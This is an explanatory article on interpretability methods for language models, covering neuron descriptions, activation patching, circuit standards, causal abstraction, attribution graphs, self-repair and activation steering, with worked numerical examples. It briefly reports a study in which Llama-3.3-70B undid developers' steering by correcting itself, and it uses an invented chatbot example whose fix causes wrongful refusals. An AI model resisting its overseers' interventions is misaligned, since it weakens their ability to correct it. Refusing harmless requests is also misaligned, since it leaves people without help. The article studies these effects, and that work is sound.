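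This test is fairly easy because the passages are random. The description "Colorado" would separate texts about Colorado from nearly all others, even if the neuron also responded to Utah. A harder test was to ablate the neuron and replace its strong activations with values a model predicted from the description. The predicted values undid 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong.

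Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter, since those are the hardest to describe. On each input they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's main MLP neurons, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports focusing on strong activations, at least for ordinary text. But a small average increase can hide a large effect on rare behaviours, which developers often worry about.

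The researchers counted each neuron's roles by grouping its activations according to which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them, so they did not have to judge whether texts looked similar. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. They found exceptions, including a neuron for Colorado that was occasionally involved in processing text about tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

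Cammarata is an author of both Goodfire studies, so independent evidence is valuable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The program is called John the Ripper, and tradition attributes the Gospel to John. An automated description based on what activates the neuron had missed this connection.

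Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A companion post reports that single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

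*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012. It compared the network's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete account of what the network did and were harder to interpret. AlexNet is much older and smaller than the language models in the recent studies, so these results and theirs could both be correct.

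The neuron studies make it much more plausible that networks have parts people can name, but they do not establish that a particular unwanted behaviour has a short description in terms of those parts. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. If flattery depended on a thousand neurons as specific as that one, researchers might name them all and still struggle to explain the flattery. Similarly, Cammarata thinks the concept of deception may be a useful starting point but probably consists of finer parts that people can identify only by looking. Cammarata therefore suggests that understanding the whole network could be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most, because each identified neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. This is speculative, and Nanda's worry about harmless-looking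 neurons that act together also applies.

### Curves and surfaces

Some properties don't fit on a single line. The days of the week repeat, so no arrangement of them along one direction can keep all neighbouring days equally close. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026) brings together evidence that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as loops. Years in history and positions in a line of text lie along smooth curves. Image models represent colours on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness.

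A loop makes it easy to add days. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, moving forward one day means turning about 51 degrees. Moving forward two days from Saturday means turning about 103 degrees, which leads to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week.

Such a loop takes two directions to describe, and neither has a natural name by itself. A sparse autoencoder could rebuild the seven points with one item for each day, but the list would not show that they form a circle or which days are next to each other. The shape also matters for intervention, because a developer who moved an activation part of the way along the straight line from Monday to Thursday could put the model into a state that corresponds to no day. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of that line is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day.

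People can still describe the loop as a whole, so curved representations are compatible with the first premise. They are also compatible with readable neurons, because a neuron that is active only for weekend days would cover one stretch of the loop, and several such neurons could cover all of it. According to a 2024 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, features with several dimensions would require little change to most existing methods, as long as the model still combines features by adding them and represents a stronger feature by a longer vector. If models did not do this, researchers would have to start again.

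## How a claimed mechanism is tested

A part of a network can have a clear name and still play no role in the behaviour a developer wants to change. The second premise of the argument from medicine is that researchers can tell the parts responsible for a behaviour from those that merely correlate with it. Researchers have good tests for ruling out wrong explanations, but showing that one explanation is right and its rivals are wrong is much harder.

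### What a probe leaves open

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and outputs a weighted sum of them:

- hidden units: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃ = x

A probe could read x equally well from h₁ and h₃, but only h₃ passes the input on, because h₁ has a weight of zero. As in the earlier example of the flattering model, the probe's accuracy does not show which of the two the network uses.

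A powerful probe may also compute the property by itself. If a model's activations preserve every word of a sentence, a large enough probe could learn to count the words even if the model never does. Researchers argued for years about how simple a probe should be and never settled the question, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

### Activation patching

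Activation patching is the most common way to test whether a network uses a part. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and record its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the matching activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

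If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation carries information that distinguishes the prompts and that later layers can use. Researchers repeat the third step across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations. One advantage is that the model actually produces the substituted value on some input.

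Barez and colleagues give a formula for the share of the difference between the two runs that a patch restores. For this example:

share restored = (patched score − Colosseum score) ÷ (Eiffel Tower score − Colosseum score)

Suppose the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and that it is 6 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −6 for the Colosseum prompt. If patching one attention head raises the Colosseum score to −2, the share is:

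(−2 − (−6)) ÷ (6 − (−6)) = 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33

The head restores a third of the difference. This share can exceed 1 if the patched run favours "Paris" even more than the Eiffel Tower run did, or fall below 0 if the patch makes "Rome" more likely. It also becomes unreliable when the two original scores are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

The result depends heavily on the choice of score. If only the two cities are possible answers, the patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 12%. Patching a second head that adds another 4 to the logit difference would raise it from 12% to 88%. The second head seems more than six times as important as the first when judged by probability, although both add the same amount to the logit difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) therefore recommends the logit difference, which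 also reveals components that work against the right answer.

### Five standards for a circuit

Researchers test whether a part of the network is sufficient to restore a behaviour by patching its activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. They test whether the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour by patching in the opposite direction. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

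A small example shows how these standards relate to three others. Suppose a model's score on a task is the larger of P and Q, plus R. P and Q are both 6 and R is 4, so the score is 10. A researcher proposes that P and R form the circuit and tests this by setting parts to zero.

| Standard | Question | Result for P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | How much of the score remains when only the circuit runs? | All 10 points |
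| Necessity | How much of the score disappears without the circuit? | 4 points, because Q still supplies 6 |
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit do what the model does? | It gives the same score, but reacts differently to the loss of P |
| Completeness | Does the circuit include everything that contributes? | No, it omits Q |
| Minimality | Does every part of the circuit make a difference? | Yes, the score falls to 4 without P and to 6 without R |

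Researchers do not use these words consistently. Barez and colleagues note that many consider a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient, while others report only how much of the model's performance the circuit reproduces. The 87% that Wang and colleagues obtained for the indirect object circuit measures sufficiency. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, make minimality part of the definition of a circuit.

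Completeness and minimality can conflict when a network has backup components. Adding Q would make the circuit complete, but Q would then look superfluous, because removing it alone changes nothing. A fairer test of minimality is whether a component matters once some of the others are removed, and Q passes this test when P is missing. In GPT-2 small, backup name mover heads play the same role as Q.

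Completeness is especially important for intervention. A developer who knew only that P and R were sufficient might expect ablating them to eliminate the behaviour, but 6 of the 10 points would remain. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size, since removing almost any large group of heads may damage a model.

### Causal abstraction

These standards measure which parts matter. To test a claim about what the parts compute, a researcher can use causal abstraction. The researcher writes a simple causal model, with a few variables and the rules that connect them, and matches each variable to a part of the network. If the match is right, replacing a variable's value with its value from another input should change the causal model's answer in the same way that replacing the corresponding activations changes the network's answer.

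Sutter and colleagues use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if the first two items match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. One causal model has a variable L for whether the first pair matches and a variable R for whether the second pair does, and answers "yes" when L and R are equal:

- Input A, A, B, C: L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
- Input D, E, F, F: L is false and R is true, so the answer is "no".
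- First input with L from the second: L and R are both false, so the answer is "yes".

The researcher then runs the network on the first input, with the activations that supposedly hold L copied from the second. Both inputs lead to "no" on their own, so a patch that merely carried over the second input's answer would fail the test. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree.

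Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores a variable such as L. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which uses training to find directions that, when swapped, produce the answers the causal model predicts. Training makes the search much faster, but it also means the researchers chose the location because it passes the test.

### Attribution graphs

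Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis, and researchers looking at a large model's answer may not have one. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 partly to supply hypotheses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them in four steps:

1. They train a set of features to replace the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time.
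2. For a particular prompt, they take the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms that correct the remaining differences. The replacement model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though nobody can interpret the error terms.
3. They draw a graph that connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second.
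4. They remove the least influential features and links. This typically leaves a tenth of the original number of nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The graph is still a hypothesis, because the replacement model could reach the original model's output by a different route. The researchers therefore test it by changing the same features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a replacement model with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas appeared to link "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Causal abstraction requires this kind of swap.

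Their best-known example concerns rhyme. Given a line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one only at the end. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. Adding a feature for "green" made it write towards that word. The change affected the ending only when they made it at the line break.

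When researchers injected the feature for a word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. This shows that such features can control the ending, but suppressing an already active feature is a better test of whether the model was using it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the features they identified may not represent all of its plans.

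Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are success cases. Ameisen and colleagues report broader measurements from a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the corrections for each prompt, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects diverged more with each layer.

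The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to some tokens and not others, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model. This would be a serious gap in an explanation of the indirect object task, where the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where other heads attend.

### Patches that use dormant pathways

An intervention can have exactly the expected effect and still mislead researchers about how the network normally works. In the three-unit network, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) when x is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x is 5. Patching h₃ from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But Makelov and colleagues get the same result by patching along a direction that combines the other two units:

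- direction: (0.71, 0.71, 0)
- activation along it: 0.71 in the first run and 3.54 in the second, a difference of 2.83
- patched units: (1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1)
- output: 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5

In normal use, h₁ never affects the output and h₂ is always 0. The patch takes the difference between the inputs' h₁ values and transfers part of it to h₂, which activates an otherwise dormant pathway.

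Makelov and colleagues found what looked like the same effect in GPT-2 small. They chose an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the indirect object task and trained a direction in it. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the component of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, patching reduced the difference by only 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream passed this test, since its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

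Geiger and other developers of distributed alignment search disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024). They applied the same test to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine pathway. Removing the component that the output weights ignore reduced the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject h₃ as well. They also noted that patches in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with an interchange accuracy of about 85% in some of their own work. They considered the low rate a failure to find any relevant structure.

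The objection about the small network is sound, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden units can make the suspicious direction look like the genuine one. Their evidence from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. A component that shifts the logit difference by almost half may not change the answer by itself, but three such components together would. It is also odd for one direction to have such a large effect when the layer containing it has almost none.

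Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when researchers divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises the output by 4, patching along (0.71, −0.71, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. The total is an increase of 4, which is also the effect of patching all three units together. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

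Training that rewards the largest possible effect tends to select such parts. In one small model that judged film reviews, a direction learned in this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to target the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They tested this just before the output in fourteen models. Their results suggest checking any learned direction by patching the whole activation at the same place and comparing the effects.

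A dormant pathway may be enough for a developer who only wants to change an output. But finding one is poor evidence about what normally causes the behaviour, so it can support the third premise, that researchers know where to act, without supporting the second.

### Many explanations for one network

Even a very small network can have thousands of explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

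The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logical operations, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their variables. This search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

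The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations growing from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

This result is partly due to a lenient test. A circuit counted as perfect if it was sufficient, even if the full network did not depend on it, so some of the 85 may be spare routes like Q. That leniency does not explain the 159 mappings, which had passed interchange tests. Language models also learn far more than one task, which may reduce the number of alternative explanations, but nobody can check this by listing every explanation of a large model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem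 to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well. That is reasonable when they all lead to the same intervention. When they point to different neurons, a developer can try intervening on each set, but explanations that agree on every tested input may still imply different side effects on other inputs.

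### Mappings that do too much

The interchange test also depends on how freely researchers may match variables to activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that every input produces a distinct activation, which allows a sufficiently complicated mapping to act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved in a swap and supply an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The match then comes from the mapping rather than from the network's own computation, a problem that also arises with overly powerful probes.

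In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings to reach 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect object task with Pythia language models that still had random weights. Trained models too small to learn the task also matched the algorithm well.

There are two partial remedies. Restricting the mapping to linear ones, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it, made the accuracy follow the model's actual ability much more closely as training progressed. The restriction is justified only if networks really do store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear way, although this may partly be because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods. (The restriction still allows loops such as the days of the week, which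 lie within a plane.)

The other remedy is to test a mapping on inputs that differ substantially from those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A mapping that captured the model's own procedure should have worked for both sets.

### A microprocessor with a known design

Researchers can judge a method more reliably by trying it on a system that people already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this for neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

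In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked whether several games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each transistor performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game, and one game happened to depend on it where the others did not. But someone who knew nothing about computers might have concluded from the same accurate measurements that the chip contained Donkey Kong transistors. Other methods, such as looking for correlations between transistors, also found patterns without revealing how the chip processes information.

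Jonas and Kording could recognise these failures because engineers had designed the chip and documented how it works. Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model, so interpretability researchers also test their methods on networks with known mechanisms, such as ones whose weights they set by hand, and on shared benchmarks. Knowing the task is not enough. Méloux and colleagues knew that their network computed XOR but still could not tell which of the explanations was right. A method that fails on a known mechanism is unlikely to deserve trust elsewhere. Success is important evidence for a method, but the method could still fail on a language model if training has organised that model very differently.

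## What makes an intervention precise

Once researchers have found the parts responsible for a behaviour, developers still have to change them without breaking anything else. The fourth premise of the argument from medicine is that acting on those parts changes the behaviour, changes little else, and keeps working. People often call such an intervention precise, but an intervention can be precise in some respects but not in others.

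### Five properties to measure

| Property | Question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | How much does the unwanted behaviour decrease? | Its rate on test prompts, before and after |
| Specificity | How much does other behaviour change? | The rates of other behaviours |
| Generality | Does the change hold for new wordings and settings? | The rate on paraphrases, in other languages or in longer conversations |
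| Durability | Does it survive further training or pressure? | The rate after fine-tuning, or when users try to get round it |
| Predictability | Did the developers know the result in advance? | The gap between their forecast and the outcome |

Researchers who edit facts in language models usually report three measures, which *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) describes. If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, efficacy is whether the model completes the edited sentence with "Rome". Paraphrase success is whether it gives the same answer to a differently worded question, and neighbourhood success is whether it still places the Louvre in Paris. Cheng and colleagues also measure durability, by counting how many of the successful edits stop working after fine-tuning. The overall success rate can hide these losses, because fine-tuning also makes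 some failed edits start to work.

An edit to a model's weights can persist after its effect on behaviour has largely disappeared. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that fine-tuning could largely restore a behaviour that an edit had suppressed, while reversing on average only 0.4% of the edit. Developers who checked only that the edited weights were still in place would have missed the behaviour's return.

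Predictability matters because nobody can test every behaviour. If developers know which side effects to expect, they can test for those first.

### Small changes can have wide effects

The amount of the network an intervention changes can be a poor measure of its precision. The email scorer from the first section has six weights, and its output is A + 2B. Changing only the weight between B and the output, from 2 to 0, lowers the first email's score from 7 to 5 and the second's from 14 to 0. Doubling both weights leading into A and halving the one leading out of it changes half of the network's weights, but every email keeps its score because A's doubled activation counts for half as much.

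Large models have similarly influential parts. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. By contrast, some of the edits Glass and colleagues tested change weights throughout the network, with the strength in each layer chosen to affect the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts as little as possible.

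### A worked comparison

Suppose a chatbot writes a scam email 40% of the time when someone asks for one. Its developers try two remedies. The first is a weight edit aimed at a direction that they believe drives the behaviour. The second is an unguided method, ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good refusals. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Measure | Before | Weight edit | Fine-tuning |
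|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails, test prompts | 40% | 4% | 12% |
| Scam emails, paraphrases | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| Wrongful refusals of harmless requests | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| Scam emails, test prompts, after further training | 40% | 13% | 26% |
| Developers' forecast of wrongful refusals | – | 8% | 2% |

On the test prompts, the edit eliminates 90% of the scam emails and fine-tuning eliminates 70%. On paraphrases of those prompts, the edit eliminates 45% and fine-tuning 60%. Reporting only the first result would hide fine-tuning's advantage on paraphrases.

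Harmless requests are far more common than requests for scam emails, so even a small rise in the rate of wrongful refusals produces many of them. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are for scam emails, phrased in users' own words so that the paraphrase rates apply, and the rest are harmless. The edit prevents 18 scam emails and causes 693 additional wrongful refusals, or about 39 for each email prevented. Fine-tuning prevents 24 scam emails and causes 297 additional wrongful refusals, or about 12 for each email prevented.

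The edit lasts better. Glass and colleagues measure durability as the share of the original effect that remains:

share preserved = (rate before − rate after further training) ÷ (rate before − rate after the intervention)

For the edit this is (40 − 13) ÷ (40 − 4) = 0.75, and for fine-tuning it is (40 − 26) ÷ (40 − 12) = 0.5. The formula assumes that the further training would have left the original model's rate at 40%, so developers should check this by giving an unmodified copy the same training. The edit's side effect was also easier to predict, as the developers' forecast was off by one percentage point for the edit and three for fine-tuning.

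Fine-tuning would probably be better for a chatbot that is about to go into service, while a company that expects to keep training the model might prefer the edit. Combining the measures into one score would obscure this choice. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour, divided by the total size of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Even accidental improvements in the controls therefore lower the score. On the test prompts, with wrongful refusals as the only control, the edit scores 36 ÷ (36 + 7) = 0.84 and fine-tuning scores 28 ÷ (28 + 3) = 0.90. If the developers add ten more controls and the edit shifts each by one point, the same edit's score drops to 0.68. Scores are therefore comparable only when researchers use the same controls.

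*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) gives one score for the improvement in the target behaviour, as a share of the possible improvement, and a separate one for the typical size of the change in everything else. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report every dimension they evaluate, not only the favourable ones.

### Parts that serve several behaviours

The developers in the example might have foreseen the wrongful refusals, because the direction they edited was also active on genuine bank messages, which often urge people to act quickly. This could happen in two ways, and choosing a better direction would fix only one of them.

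The network may represent scams and bank messages along different directions that overlap. Take (1, 0) as the direction for scams and (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for bank messages:

- If the developers remove everything along the scam direction, a bank message at full strength becomes (0, 0.8). Its reading along its own direction falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- If they instead remove everything along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the bank direction, bank messages are unaffected. But a scam becomes (0.36, 0.48), so 0.36 of its original reading remains.

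An intervention can either remove the scam signal completely and lose 36% of the bank signal, or protect the bank signal and leave 36% of the scam signal. The 36% is the square of the overlap between the two signals, which is 0.6 here. With an overlap of 0.1, it would be 1%.

Both behaviours may instead use the same feature, such as one for urgency. No choice of direction can then separate them. The developers would have to intervene later in the network, where the two computations diverge, or only on some inputs.

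Side effects of this kind are common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored three language models on 67 behaviours and found that steering one behaviour typically shifted 22 to 33 others. Steering in random directions had almost no effect, so the side effects did not come merely from disturbing the activations. A single pattern, answers becoming more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

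The overlap between two steering directions predicted these side effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that overlap is symmetrical, while side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the side effects without steering the model. From ordinary text, they learned how activations at the steered layer relate to activations a few layers later, and used probes to estimate which behaviours would change there. For the largest predicted effects, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. They were less successful at predicting the size of the effects, for which knowing only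 how easily each behaviour shifts in general worked better.

The fourth premise requires that an intervention change little besides the unwanted behaviour. This is harder when behaviours share parts of the network, because changing a part can disrupt the other behaviours that use it. The premise can therefore hold for one behaviour and fail for another in the same model. To test it, researchers have to study the circuit for the unwanted behaviour and find out which other behaviours depend on its parts.

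### Self-repair

An intervention can also do too little if other parts of the network make up for the one that developers removed. While checking the indirect object circuit in 2022, Wang and colleagues found that ablating all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the eight backup name mover heads largely compensated.

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours redundant components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution in response. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the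 leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost effect on the answer's logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in some models.

Later studies found several causes of self-repair, some of which can hardly be called repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in a range of models on ordinary text. Compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss. One cause was normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for around 30% of a head's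 direct effect.

Another cause of self-repair was a small number of neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 10 points to the right answer's score and a later neuron subtracts 7 in response, for a net gain of 3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. No other component has taken over the head's role, but the network appears to have repaired 70% of the damage. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already identified a head that cancels earlier output in this way, one of the negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) showed that this head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. This behaviour accounted for 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

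Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. Instead of just removing a signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 (invented values) contributes −2 when the signal is normal, 1 when it is absent and 4 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the first two cases would conclude that the component had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it to make up for the lost signal, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 components tested across the four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal in this way. So did seven of the ten heads tested in the indirect object circuit. Normalisation explained at most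 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two studies measured different things. The main evidence comes from true-or-false judgements at a single token, so the rule may not hold for longer answers.

If it holds more widely, developers could estimate the compensation before they intervene. For now, they can look for backups directly. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each head in GPT-2 small mattered before and after removing the three name movers, then ranked the heads by the increase. The ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

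The fourth premise requires that acting on the responsible parts change the behaviour, and self-repair can prevent this. Self-repair is easier to detect than drug resistance, because the model compensates as soon as it runs, so an ordinary test of the behaviour will include the effect. A model can also compensate over the course of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that in 3.8% of cases it explicitly corrected itself and returned to the task while the steering was still active. They warn that the same tendency could interfere with beneficial steering.

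Developers can respond by removing the backups too, but this may make the intervention less specific. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. Removing them would make the intervention on the indirect object task more complete but would probably damage the model's handling of names elsewhere.

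## Changing activations while the model runs

Developers who have found a direction linked to an unwanted behaviour can steer the model, adding the direction to its activations or removing it from them, without changing the weights. (Developers can also steer a model during training, for different reasons.)

### Adding and removing a direction

Suppose a layer's activations consist of just two numbers. Researchers collect some flattering answers and some candid ones, and average the activations over each set. The averages are (6, 5) for flattery and (2, 2) for candour:

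- difference: (6, 5) − (2, 2) = (4, 3)
- length of the difference: √(4² + 3²) = 5
- direction v: (4, 3) ÷ 5 = (0.8, 0.6)

The model then processes a new message, and its activation h is (3, 4). The reading along v, written h·v, is 3×0.8 + 4×0.6 = 4.8. Steering by addition replaces h with h + αv, where α is the strength:

- α = 5: (3, 4) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (7, 7), which has a reading of 9.8
- α = −5: (3, 4) − 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1, 1), which has a reading of −0.2

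Removal by projection subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

h − (h·v)v = (3, 4) − 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.84, 1.12)

The reading is now 0, and would be 0 for any h. Subtracting a fixed amount is cruder, because with α = −5, a reading of 1 would become −4.

Projection can push the reading below its normal level, though. The average candid answer has a reading of 2.8, but projection sets the reading to 0. Lowering it to 2.8 instead gives (1.4, 2.8), which is the equivalent of ablating a part by setting it to its average. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses another variant, which removes the direction only when the reading is positive.

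The right α depends on the size of the activations, which varies between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so a relative strength of 0.2 adds one unit of v. An activation ten times as long would get ten units.

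### Where the directions come from

A difference of averages captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. If most of the flattering answers are about essays and most of the candid ones are about code, v will partly be a direction for essays. Xenos and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A direction based on averages then pointed mostly towards the topic, and its steering score fell by 46%. Their own method keeps only the parts of the direction along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, and its score fell by 12%.

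The weights of a probe also form a direction, but the best direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation's first number is flattery plus formality, and its second is formality alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives flattery, so a good probe would learn the direction (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises flattery by 2 and lowers formality by 1, whereas adding (1, 0) raises flattery by 1 and leaves formality unchanged.

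In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder reads the activations, and the decoder separately stores each item's direction. For this reason, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the decoder's direction as the feature.

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so researchers can steer with that vector without calculating a direction from examples. They could also look up which texts activate the neuron to get some idea of the side effects to expect.

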